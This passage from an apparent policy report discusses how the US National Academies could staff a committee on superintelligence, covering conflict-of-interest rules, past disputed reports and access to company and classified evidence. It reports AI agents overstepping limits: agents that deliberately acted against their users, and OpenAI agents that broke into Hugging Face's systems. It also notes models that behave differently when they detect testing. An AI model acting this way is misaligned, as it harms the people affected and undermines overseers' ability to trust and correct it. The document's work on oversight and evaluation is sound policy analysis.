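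That count misses some AI researchers, because members choose one primary section and AI draws on several fields. Bin Yu, a Berkeley statistician who works on machine learning, has applied mathematics as her primary section in the National Academy of Sciences directory. But even twice that count would be less than 1% of the academy.

The share is unlikely to grow quickly. The academy elects at most 120 members and 30 international members a year, across all of science. Five of the 150 who joined in 2021 were computing researchers (Wright, 2021, *National Academy of Sciences Elects 120 Members and 30 International Members!*), as were five of the 105 who joined in 2015 (Wright, 2015, *National Academy of Sciences Elects New Members*). At five a year, the section would need about 17 years to double, even if no one in it died. New members are typically 20 or more years into their careers. On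 that pattern, a researcher who finished a doctorate on AI safety in 2018 could expect election in about 2038.

The National Academy of Engineering has many more computer scientists. More than 280 of its living members are in computer science, roughly a tenth of the 2,642 members reported in ACHR News' *National Academy of Engineering Elects 114 Members and 21 International Members*. In one earlier year, 17 of the 106 people it elected were computer scientists, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nae's Newest Members Include 17 Computer Scientists*.

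Many of the best-known AI researchers belong to an academy. Geoffrey Hinton joined the National Academy of Engineering in 2016, Yann LeCun in 2017, Stuart Russell in 2025 and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in 2026. The National Academy of Sciences elected LeCun in 2021 and Yoshua Bengio in 2025. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis are also Fellows of the Royal Society. They disagree sharply about the danger, and LeCun is far less worried than Hinton or Bengio. An academy that chose only from its own members could therefore still assemble a committee that leaned heavily either way.

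It would have more trouble finding specialists in alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike helped develop the training of models on human feedback, now a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. Neither is on either academy's computer science list.

### Where elected members still hold power

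A committee may contain few elected members, but elected members control much of the process around it. A Council of five officers and 12 councillors from the membership governs the National Academy of Sciences, and the engineering and medicine academies also elect councils. Councillors from all three make up the governing board that oversees studies, according to the National Academies' *Who We Are*. Through the board, members therefore decide whether a study of superintelligence goes ahead and which questions it will address. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves the provisional committee. Neil Shubin, an evolutionary biologist, has been president since July 2026.

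Elected members also run the Report Review Committee, which oversees the review that every report must pass. The National Academies listed 16 people on it in August 2026. Only one, Fred Schneider of Cornell University, is a computer scientist, and his field is computer security. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a specialist in engineering risk analysis, would also be useful, but six of the others work in health or medicine and none is an alignment researcher.

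This matters less than it might seem, because the reviewers come from outside and can be specialists. But someone still has to choose the right specialists and notice when a committee has brushed aside a serious objection. For a study of superintelligence, the Report Review Committee should appoint an arbiter who knows the alignment literature.

### Finding people who understand alignment

An academy usually recognises an expert by a long record of papers in respected journals, prizes and a senior university post. Alignment is a young field, and few people in it have such a record. Alignment researchers publish much of their work at conferences, as preprints, in company reports or on websites such as the Alignment Forum. Many of the people with the most direct experience work for AI companies, which would normally disqualify them from the committee.

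Citation counts don't help much either. A researcher who made models more capable may have far more citations than one who found a flaw in a safety method, though the committee might need the latter more. The field also has no settled body of results that everyone in it must know. One alignment researcher may train models to follow instructions, another may study what goes on inside them, and a third may doubt that either approach would work on a system much more capable than people.

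Choosing evidence for the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI risks that Bengio leads, has posed a similar problem. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report's writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed, and that they judge sources partly by originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Academy staff could judge candidates in much the same way, by asking each for two or three pieces of work and sending them to researchers from rival camps. A candidate whose critics considered their work careful would be a safer choice than one admired by only one side.

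### Specialists or generalists

Another option is to rely less on AI researchers. Risk analysts, safety engineers and statisticians have experience with dangerous technologies that AI researchers mostly lack. Safety engineers know how accidents happen when every component works as designed, or when managers under pressure skip a check. Statisticians can calculate how little a run of successful tests proves about a rare failure. If a model passed 1,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. These experts also have less to lose from the verdict, because their careers do not depend on whether AI development continues.

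The academies have many members with relevant expertise outside AI. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who studies accidents in complex systems controlled by software, has been a member of the US National Academy of Engineering since 2000. A committee of generalists could also hear AI experts as witnesses, much as the Royal Academy of Engineering suggested for subjects in which every expert has a conflict of interest.

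However, generalists' methods may not fit the subject. The calculation above assumes that future use will resemble the tests. A valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, so 1,000 clean results could be very weak evidence of safety. Generalists might not know enough to ask about this, or to recognize when a company's scientist gives a confident but mistaken answer. They could also apply a familiar method, such as multiplying the failure rates of components, and produce a precise number that almost no evidence supports.

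So generalists shouldn't write the report alone, but the objections to them are mainly reasons to add specialists to the committee. A committee made up only of AI researchers is harder to justify, because whether people will build superintelligence safely depends partly on how organisations behave, and machine-learning research gives no special insight into that.

### Could a conference speak for the field instead?

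NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has a rival claim to represent AI researchers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University argued in 2025 that there was no real mechanism for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and that NeurIPS should provide one. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and it received over 25,000 submissions in 2025. Bommasani compared NeurIPS with AI summits, other conferences and advisory bodies, but did not consider national academies.

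Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. They express uncertainty in standard terms tied to stated probabilities. For NeurIPS, he proposes three inexpensive trials: a working group that meets through the year, a track for papers that help build consensus, and conference debates with surveys before and after. Researchers in natural language processing ran a comparable survey in 2022, with questions on industry influence and concerns about artificial general intelligence.

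Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business, and he replies that the conference already publishes on policy and has often widened its scope. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who differ on the big questions can still agree on questions of measurement, such as which tests of AI models to trust and which thresholds (for example, the computing power used in training) should bring a model under regulation.

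The second reply works for those examples but less well for superintelligence. People can agree on a good test and still be far from agreeing that nobody will lose control of a system that doesn't exist yet. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes and can play down extreme ones. He also acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

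NeurIPS also has close ties to industry through its attendees, leadership and funding. Bommasani thinks it could manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. Under those rules, a paper can go to a different reviewer when one has a conflict, but a large part of the conference could have the same conflict over whether to lift a ban on superintelligence. Attendance also doesn't prove expertise, since recruiters and journalists go too.

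NeurIPS would be more useful as a source of evidence than as a judge. A committee would need a survey to measure scientific consensus, and NeurIPS could reach thousands of researchers with it. Surveying them before and after a debate would show whether their opinions were stable. The committee could then check who had answered, separate company employees from everyone else, and compare the results with the views of safety specialists. Academies have done somewhat similar checking before. In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an international body of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures.

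### A committee of fifteen

Suppose the task combined an assessment of control methods with a finding on what scientists believe. A 15-seat committee might look like this.

| Seats | Kind of member | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chair with experience of disputed risks, from outside AI | Has no earlier position on AI to defend |
| 3 | Alignment researchers from different schools | Can explain what each method does and where it might fail |
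| 2 | Machine-learning researchers who have trained large models | Know how models change as they grow |
| 2 | Specialists in testing AI models | Can judge what test results show, including whether a model could have recognised the test |
| 1 | Computer security expert | Can assess whether someone could steal a model, or whether it could get out of its developer's control |
| 1 | Risk analyst | Can combine uncertain evidence and show which assumptions matter |
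| 1 | Safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power | Knows what evidence regulators require in other dangerous industries |
| 2 | Statisticians, one of them a survey specialist | Can check claims from tests and measure scientific opinion |
| 1 | Social scientist who studies organisations | Can assess whether developers would use the safety methods under pressure |
| 1 | Philosopher or lawyer who works on risk | Can point out where a finding depends on a value judgment |

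Seven of the 15 members would be AI researchers, enough to check each other's claims, but they would have to persuade at least one person from another field to form a majority. Committees aim for agreement and seldom need to vote, but an argument that convinces only AI researchers probably isn't yet strong enough to support a finding of safety.

The three alignment seats would be the hardest to fill. One should go to someone who expects current methods to carry over to much more capable systems, and another to someone who expects them to fail. The third could go to a researcher known for finding faults in safety claims from both sides. Three people can't cover the whole field, so the committee would need to hear from others in its public sessions.

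Elected members could fill perhaps four or five seats, including the chair, who would need enough standing to defend an unwelcome report before Congress. The academy should appoint the best candidate for an alignment seat, even if that person is 32 and has never published in a journal, ahead of a famous computer scientist who has only recently taken up the subject.

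## Conflicts of interest on an AI safety committee

The best candidate for an alignment seat may well work for an AI company or have left one last year. Whether that person can serve depends on the financial rules in the National Academies' September 2021 policy. The Academies adopted it after years of complaints about committee members with ties to the industries they were assessing.

### What disqualifies a candidate

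Under the National Academies policy, candidates have a conflict of interest if they own an asset whose value the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. Such assets include shares, patents and stakes in businesses, but not diversified funds or any asset worth less than $15,000. The holdings of a spouse, partner or dependent child also count.

Candidates also have a conflict if they currently work for an organisation with such an interest, consult for it for pay, act as its expert witness or sit on its board. Any amount of pay counts, even a small consulting fee. However, research funding from a company is acceptable if the company awards it on merit and does not restrict how the researcher does the work or publishes the results.

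Someone with a conflict can still serve if the National Academies judge the conflict unavoidable, which they can do only after failing to find anyone else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict. The Academies must then post the conflict on their website when the committee forms and record it in the report.

Weaker ties require only disclosure. These include jobs and paid work for affected companies that ended within the past five years, unpaid advice to those companies, and work for any organisation that has taken a public position on a central issue. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, also requires members to disclose public positions, including those in speeches and social media posts. Members must also disclose anything else that could seriously affect how the public sees the committee. For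 a study of fuel efficiency, this would include having an adult daughter who is a senior engineer at a carmaker.

### Six candidates

Suppose a committee is advising Congress on whether to lift a ban on superintelligence. Its report could directly affect AI companies and their chip suppliers. Six hypothetical candidates for the committee would fare as follows.

| Candidate | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
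| Employee of an AI laboratory who owns shares in it | Out, unless the conflict is unavoidable | The job alone is a conflict, and so are shares worth $15,000 or more |
| Professor who earns $5,000 a year advising a laboratory | Out, unless the conflict is unavoidable | Any current consulting fee is a conflict |
| Professor with $14,000 of shares in a chip maker | May sit | The holding is below the $15,000 limit |
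| Professor with an unrestricted, merit-based grant from a laboratory | May sit | Such grants are exempt, even from the ordinary disclosure rules |
| Signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence* | May sit, but must disclose | A public position is not a financial conflict |
| Director of a group that campaigns for a ban | May sit in principle, but must disclose | The group has a public position but probably no financial interest that counts |

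Some of these results are odd, because the rule depends heavily on payment and an unpaid adviser might be just as close to the company as a paid one. The professor who earns $5,000 could join the committee if she ended the arrangement and disclosed it. She could also join if she kept giving the same advice without pay and disclosed that.

The share limit has a similar weakness. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out in a letter to the academy's president that a member could hold just under $15,000 in each of any number of companies. Our professor could therefore own $14,000 of shares in each of five AI and chip companies, $70,000 in all, and still have no conflict under the rules. But if she owned only one of these holdings and it rose by a little over 7%, it would pass the limit and she would have to report it. Investments in diversified funds are exempt whatever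 their size. If a chip maker made up 7% of an index fund, a $400,000 retirement account in that fund would include $28,000 of the chip maker's shares.

POGO also objects to the exemption for grants, because a researcher who depends on a company's money has a reason to please it even if the grant has no conditions. That seems right for a professor whose grant is up for renewal. But the exemption does not cover grants that restrict publication, so it would not cover her if the laboratory could stop her from publishing an unflattering result.

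The campaign director is the hardest case. The financial rules disqualify an unpaid board member of an AI company but not the salaried head of a campaign against those companies. But someone whose job is to argue for a ban would struggle to show the open mind that the policy requires. Staff would be wise to turn the director down, along with the head of any group that campaigns against a ban. If a group were paying for the study, its director could serve only by taking no part in the group's decisions on the subject, which a director could hardly do.

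The statement of task could change some of these results. A study that only described what researchers know about controlling AI would have a less predictable effect on company profits than one that advised on whether to lift a ban. More people with industry ties might then qualify for the committee, even if the sponsor narrowed the question for other reasons.

### The pain report

The National Academies wrote these rules after their earlier ones failed. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, the forerunner of the National Academy of Medicine, published a report on pain at the order of Congress. The report estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain and warned against efforts to restrict the use of opioid painkillers.

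Nine of the 19 committee members had financial ties to makers of those painkillers within three years of their work on the report, according to an investigation by the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and MedPage Today that the Press Herald carried. Some had consulted for drug companies, and others had been officers or board members of groups that took the companies' money. The report did not disclose these ties, and the policy at the time kept members' declarations confidential.

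Drug companies cited the figure of 100 million when seeking approval for new opioids. The head of the Food and Drug Administration once cited it as the number of people in "severe" chronic pain, although that claim was not in the report. Michael Von Korff, a pain researcher who said the figure came from a paper he had co-authored, called it "a little misleading". He estimated that only 10% to 15% of adults had a substantial work disability because of chronic pain.

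The National Academy of Medicine (2023) replied that all 19 members were free of conflicts under the guidelines then in force and that the National Institutes of Health paid for the whole study. It said the figure came from a new analysis of a national survey and that a separate international study had produced a similar one. Readers couldn't take the members' ties into account until journalists revealed them three years later. The ties don't prove that anyone inflated the figure, but the secrecy became a reason to distrust the report.

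### The dispute over the crops committee

A second dispute concerned a 2016 National Academies report that found genetically engineered crops largely safe. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University and Tim Schwab of the advocacy group Food & Water Watch looked for financial interests among the 20 committee members who wrote it. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* (2017) describes their search of the members' CVs, the disclosures in their journal articles, news stories and US patent records from 2012 to 2016. They counted six kinds of interest, including patents on such crops and research money from companies with a stake in them.

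Six members had ten such interests between them. Five had research funding from companies, five had patents or patent applications, and four of them had both. All ten interests favoured the crops, and the report disclosed none of them.

Krimsky and Schwab used a stricter test than the National Academies did. They looked back three years and set no minimum value, whereas the policy of the time covered current interests and ignored investments up to $10,000. They thought five of the six members probably had conflicts even under the academies' own rules. They also found that someone had sent the academies a letter documenting the patents and research funding of two of the six. They could not see most grants, any private investments or the academies' internal reviews.

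The National Academies (2017) called the analysis "unfair and disingenuous" the day after it appeared, and said every committee member had complied with the policy. The committee defended itself in a letter to a newspaper, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies of Sciences rebuke claim 2016 GMO crops report 'tainted'*. The committee wrote that the academies had checked all 20 members and found no conflicts, and that leaders of 15 academic societies had independently examined the report and endorsed it. The academies had also posted the funding sources of hundreds of the studies the committee cited.

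The endorsement is good evidence that the report was sound, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about disclosure, because a member can write an accurate chapter and still have a patent that readers should know about. The academies could have answered the complaint by explaining why each of the ten interests did not count, but their reviews of members were confidential.

### Four years of reform

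Within two months the academies had changed course. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in April 2017 that complaints about the pain and crops reports had led them to review their conflict-of-interest policy, last updated in 2003. They made two changes at once. Reports would now name any committee members with conflicts, who had previously been named only on the website, and staff would have to follow the same reporting rules as committee members.

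The same article shows how much the number of conflicts found depends on how a conflict is defined. The academies had used about 5,500 experts the year before and identified relevant conflicts in 14, or about 0.25%. Krimsky and Schwab cite a 2006 investigation by a public-interest group that found financial ties to industry among nearly one in five members of 21 committees.

The larger changes took much longer. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that in May 2017 the academies were also considering whether to count past ties and change the dollar limits. More than two years later the 2003 policy was still in force, according to The BMJ's *Investigation into National Academies reveals recent industry ties among scientists* (2019). The journal found that seven of the 15 members of a new panel on opioid prescribing had disclosed ties to the drug or healthcare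 industry in their recent papers, though the academies had declared the panel free of conflicts.

In February 2021 the academies published a report on drug companies that sell medicines in vials too large for most patients, who pay for what doctors throw away. The committee advised Congress not to make the companies refund the waste. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that at least seven of the committee's 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while he served. Two more members had conflicts that the academies had disclosed as unavoidable, so at least nine of the 14 had some tie to the industry.

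The new policy followed that September. It required members' ties and public positions from the past five years to be published, which met the main complaint about the pain and crops reports. It did much less to exclude people. Past ties still do not disqualify anyone, and the allowance for assets rose from $10,000 to $15,000, although Krimsky and Schwab had wanted it abolished. Some of the six crops researchers might still qualify if their company funding was unrestricted and their patents were worth little.

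### Gifts to the academy

Even if a committee's members have no conflicts of interest, the institution that appoints them may take money from the industry they are assessing. Between 2000 and 2017 the National Academy of Sciences accepted about $19 million from the Sackler family, whose company, Purdue Pharma, made the opioid OxyContin. In 2019 the BMJ put the gifts at between $10 million and $25 million, but they became a scandal only in April 2023, after the New York Times reported on them. More than 75 academy members, including eight Nobel laureates, signed a letter demanding an explanation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*.

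The academy defended itself by saying that it had never used the Sackler money for studies of opioids, had listed the gifts in its annual treasurer's reports, and had frozen the funds in 2019. It had trouble getting rid of the funds because the terms of the gifts restricted how they could be used. In April 2024 it asked a court in Washington to let it remove the Sackler name and spend the money on other work, according to the National Academies' *NAS Seeks Court's Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024).

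This could easily happen again with AI, since technology companies and the people made rich by them are obvious donors to a scientific institution. The 2021 policy covers committee members, not gifts to the academies. The National Academies' *October 2024 Policy Statement on Objectivity Independence and Excellence* (2024) promises autonomy from donors and sets a goal of more transparency about funding. For a study of superintelligence, the academies should go further and list in the report itself every recent gift from AI companies, chip makers, their major shareholders, and groups campaigning for or against a ban.

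### Careers, friends and beliefs

Financial rules don't cover every reason a committee member might prefer one verdict. A researcher who has spent ten years on a control method would gain a great deal if the committee called it reliable. Someone who runs a safety institute may find it harder to raise money after a committee reports that the problem is nearly solved. A professor may hope that the laboratories will keep hiring her students or will one day hire her, but the policy covers only present and past ties.

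Friendships are a particular problem in a field as small as alignment, where a candidate may have studied or shared a flat with people who now run company safety teams. The policy names spouses, partners and dependent children, and a candidate would disclose a close friendship only under the final category of disclosures. A candidate need only disclose her husband's job at a laboratory, but $15,000 of shares in his name would disqualify her.

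Beliefs about extinction are harder to deal with. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone may be unwilling to sign a favourable report whatever the tests show, and someone who regards extinction as science fiction may barely read the evidence for it. Under their older policy, the academies treated a fixed public position as a possible source of bias but not ordinarily as a conflict of interest. That is sensible, because people often hold strong views as a result of studying the evidence, and a committee without such people would know very little.

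Members' beliefs about the risk are also easier to balance than their financial interests. For each member who expects disaster, the academy can appoint one who doesn't. It can't balance shareholdings this way, because few experts would profit if AI companies failed. Members could write down their estimates of the risk before the first meeting and again at the end, and the academy could publish both sets anonymously in its report. If nobody's estimate had changed, readers might reasonably wonder how much the evidence had influenced the members.

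### The British approach

The Charity Commission's *Governance* page on the Royal Society lists a policy on "Conflicting interests" but gives only its title. Other British academies describe relying more on openness than on exclusion. The Academy of Medical Sciences considers varied interests among the members of its key committees "a positive attribute", as long as members declare them so that the Academy can manage them. It collects these declarations from its policy working groups as well as its Council.

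British rules can also cover more than American ones. *Conflict of Interest* (2020), from the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, lists political activity as a possible conflict, which could apply to our campaign director. The Royal Academy of Engineering mentions friends and close colleagues, at least for people reviewing job applications.

The Royal Society seems to have applied a strict test in 1999, when it reviewed Árpád Pusztai's claim that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats. According to *Royal Society*, a page on the campaigning wiki Powerbase, the society said it had excluded anyone who had already commented on the affair. Unlike the American rules, this test would exclude Hinton, Bengio and most other well-known AI researchers from a study of superintelligence because of their public statements.

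A policy of declaring and managing interests suits a field in which nearly every expert has them. It could in theory allow Hassabis to join a working group despite running Google DeepMind, while the American policy would exclude him unless his conflict was unavoidable. But readers would have to trust the academy to manage his interest well, and few critics of the AI companies would trust it to do so.

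### What to do about company staff

Excluding everyone who works for an AI company would deprive the committee of much of the knowledge of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Company staff know how a model behaved during training, which safety methods failed in unpublished work, and how much pressure there was to release on time. The crops committee faced the same difficulty. Krimsky and Schwab noted that the six members with conflicts supplied all of its expertise in plant biotechnology, plant breeding and several other key subjects.

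Including company staff on the committee would make its report easy to dismiss. Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist who helped lead an academy meeting on trust in science, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that people who dislike a report often attack the credibility of the panel. A report that judged superintelligence safe would be open to this attack if an AI company's employee had helped write it, even if that employee had been the panel's most sceptical member.

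The usual compromise is to hear company staff only as witnesses, so that the committee can question them in public without giving them a vote. But witnesses can choose what to volunteer, and they are absent when members discover in private that they misunderstood an answer. Witnesses are also subject to fewer rules than members. POGO found that the vials report relied heavily on a presentation by a Harvard professor without mentioning that drug companies partly funded the programme he headed. A committee on superintelligence should make every witness disclose such ties, send further questions in writing, and publish the answers.

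The academies could instead appoint one AI company employee and declare the conflict of interest unavoidable. They would have to show that nobody without a conflict could fill the seat, which is difficult while some academics and former employees have similar knowledge. Choosing the company would also be awkward, because its employee would help write advice that affects all its rivals.

Former employees are a better choice than current ones for the seats that need experience of training large models. They can serve once they have sold their shares, though this may take time if the company is private. They should also be free to discuss what they saw. POGO wants to disqualify anyone whom a confidentiality agreement prevents from disclosing relevant ties, and an expert who couldn't explain why a safety method had failed would be of limited use. Their knowledge will date quickly, so the committee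 would still need current staff as witnesses. Some will have left after quarrels over safety, so it would help to appoint at least one who left on good terms.

Government scientists who test AI models could also serve on the committee. The 2021 policy often allows this even when the government sponsors the study, as long as the scientists have no role in making policy on the subject.

For this study, the academies should also drop the $15,000 allowance for shares in individual AI and chip companies. A candidate can usually sell $14,000 of shares in a listed chip maker in a few minutes, so the committee would lose almost no expertise under a stricter rule. It would lose far more under POGO's proposal to disqualify people for any relevant tie in the past ten years, which would exclude most people who have ever trained a frontier model.

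## Access to company models and classified evidence

A committee that hears company staff only as witnesses needs a way to check what they tell it. But a handful of companies hold most of the evidence about how frontier models behave, and governments keep some of the rest secret.

### What a committee would need to see

A committee would probably ask for five kinds of material about existing models.

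| Material | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), or enough access to run and inspect the model freely | Whether a control method works when someone other than the developer tests it | Developer |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded behaviour the developer wanted to prevent | Developer |
| Internal test results, including those for abandoned methods | How often similar methods failed | Developer |
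| Incident reports | What models did outside planned tests, and how soon staff noticed | Developer, sometimes the victim |
| Government assessments | Dangerous abilities and security weaknesses too sensitive to publish | Government agencies |

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wants similar access for outsiders who investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. It expects a full investigation of a single incident to take weeks or months.

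An academy cannot compel access to company models or classified evidence, because its charter gives it no right to demand documents. The National Academies refuse any agreement that would impede their own standards, which presumably includes a contract that let a company strike out findings. But a committee that refused such a contract would have only the public evidence.

### Studies that depended on government secrets

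After the attacks of September 11, 2001, analysts argued in public about whether terrorists could cause a radioactive release from the pools where nuclear plants keep their used fuel. Congress asked the academies for a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public. The committee delivered the classified report in July 2004, but the public version did not come out until April 2005. The academies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants and was one of the study's sponsors, could not agree on what was safe to print. The commission worried, among other things, that readers could piece together something useful from facts that were not secret individually.

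The public could also read the regulator's criticism about three weeks before it could read the report. In a letter to Congress that March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) called some of the committee's scenarios unreasonable. It also thought the committee lacked a sound technical basis for finding that moving fuel out of the pools earlier would be prudent. The study's director called the criticism "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The published report said only that the regulator might conclude that earlier moves would be prudent at some plants.

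Secrecy delayed publication more than it reduced what the public could read. The public version, printed as *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (National Research Council, 2006), by its own account kept every finding and recommendation, with a few slightly reworded. Secrecy may have limited the committee more than it limited readers. The National Research Council noted that the committee found some of the information it needed "difficult and in some cases impossible" to obtain, including details of the threat that plants must be able to resist. The regulator agreed to supply more classified material only after a meeting in January 2005, six months after the classified report had gone to Congress.

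A study of terrorism and the electricity grid took much longer to reach the public, although its committee had used only public sources. The members finished in autumn 2007, having kept some passages vague so that attackers could not use them as instructions. The contract required the sponsor, the Department of Homeland Security, to check the text for secrets, and in August 2008 the department classified all of it. According to the foreword to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), the academies asked for the guidance behind the decision, never received it, and formally requested a new review in 2010. They published the report in November 2012, without several pages that remained classified.

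By then part of the report was out of date. The committee had thought that cyberattacks probably could not cause long blackouts, but officials at the department that had held the report back said the risk from hackers had grown since 2007, according to Nextgov's *Power grid hackers are of greater concern than influential report indicates* (2012). The academies' presidents still considered the report's key findings "highly relevant", and the department had already used it in work on emergency transformers. In *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012), the National Academies announced a planned workshop to cover what had changed. A five-year delay would do far more damage to a study of AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, in October 2021.

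In 2008 the FBI asked the academies to review the science behind its investigation of the anthrax letters that had killed five people in 2001, but not to judge anyone's guilt. The evidence reached the committee late. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the FBI first supplied about 9,000 pages, some with passages blacked out, and no written explanation of why its scientists had run each analysis. The same set of samples often had different code numbers in different documents. The FBI sometimes deflected questions as intrusions into a criminal case, even when the committee explained that they were scientific. It never gave the committee written conclusions.

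In November 2010, during its security review of the finished report, the FBI offered the committee more material. The committee accepted another 641 pages, met again in January 2011, and added a section, a finding and a recommendation, according to the preface to the National Research Council report. The new material covered samples from an overseas site where investigators suspected that a terrorist group had tried to produce anthrax. Tests of the samples had found inconsistent evidence of the strain used in the letters.

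Although the late material improved the report, the order of events is worrying. Sponsors normally can't change a finished report, but a security review lets them read it before the public and partly control when it comes out. An AI company that checked a report for trade secrets could likewise learn the verdict first, then decide whether to produce evidence that might change it.

The anthrax committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee had seen no classified material, so it could not comment on how that material had influenced the investigation. It recommended that someone review the classified work. Under the contract, the FBI's documents went into a public file when the report came out, so other scientists could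 check the committee's reading of them.

Readers had less information in the 2020 study of illnesses among US embassy staff. People posted to Havana, and later Guangzhou, had reported sudden noises, head pressure, dizziness and other symptoms, and the State Department asked the academies to assess possible causes. The committee did not see many details of the cases or of other agencies' investigations, which were classified or otherwise restricted. It judged directed radio-frequency energy "the most plausible mechanism" (quoted in Microwave News' *NAS on Embassy Illnesses*). But the National Academies' *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020) warned that nobody had proved any explanation.

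In 2023 most of the US intelligence agencies that looked into the illnesses, with access to the classified evidence, judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. The two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader could not compare the evidence behind them to decide which to believe.

### Toyota's software

Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of sudden acceleration. Toyota blamed floor mats and sticking pedals, but some drivers and safety campaigners suspected the electronics. The US Department of Transportation arranged two inquiries.

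For the technical study, NASA engineers tested cars and analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed cases, but cautioned that this did not prove such a flaw impossible. The published report had passages blacked out to protect Toyota's confidential information.

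The academies' committee relied on NASA's technical work and did not examine the software itself. Its report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), was about how the federal road safety regulator oversees electronics in cars. The committee considered the regulator justified in closing its investigation and advised the agency to get more expertise in electronics.

The following year Michael Barr, a software expert, testified against Toyota in an Oklahoma lawsuit. His team had studied the source code for about 18 months under confidentiality rules. He told the jury that the software had defects that could cause unintended acceleration, and that NASA had wrongly believed the main processor's memory had a certain protection against errors. The jury found against Toyota, which then settled. One verdict does not establish what happened in other crashes. But if Barr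 was right, the academies had relied on an examination that started from a false belief about the car, and their committee could not have noticed the error because it never saw the code.

### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Outsiders now get a closer look at frontier models than the academies' committee got at Toyota's software, though on the companies' terms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, and published how often the model went beyond its assignment in simulated exercises. Ordinary customers could not have run that test. But tests of a finished model reveal little about how the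 company trained it or which methods failed. The institute also has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, so a committee would want to see its unpublished results.

METR has had access to more of the companies' internal information. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it extensive unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The published report still documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

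That July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. A committee could therefore read a company's entire incident log and still not learn of things the company had missed.

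Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, studying what the agents had done and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They state at the start of their report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The grid committee could not offer its readers the same assurance for five years.

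Some readers thought the investigators' access was too narrow. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one complained that the investigators could not use the model responsible for 95% of the activity, and that they had analysed the transcripts with an AI model that was itself involved in the incident. Someone replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information when their original access fell short. That is to OpenAI's credit, but it also means that OpenAI decided each time how much they would see.

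Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised longer-term access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this. An evaluator who stays for a year can follow up an odd result or watch managers make a safety decision, which is hard to do in six days. How useful these evaluators were to an academy would depend on whether they could open any record they wanted, publish without the company's approval, and talk to the committee in private. A company could also withdraw its voluntary pledge, perhaps just when the evaluators find something serious.

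### Clearances, borrowed tests and legal powers

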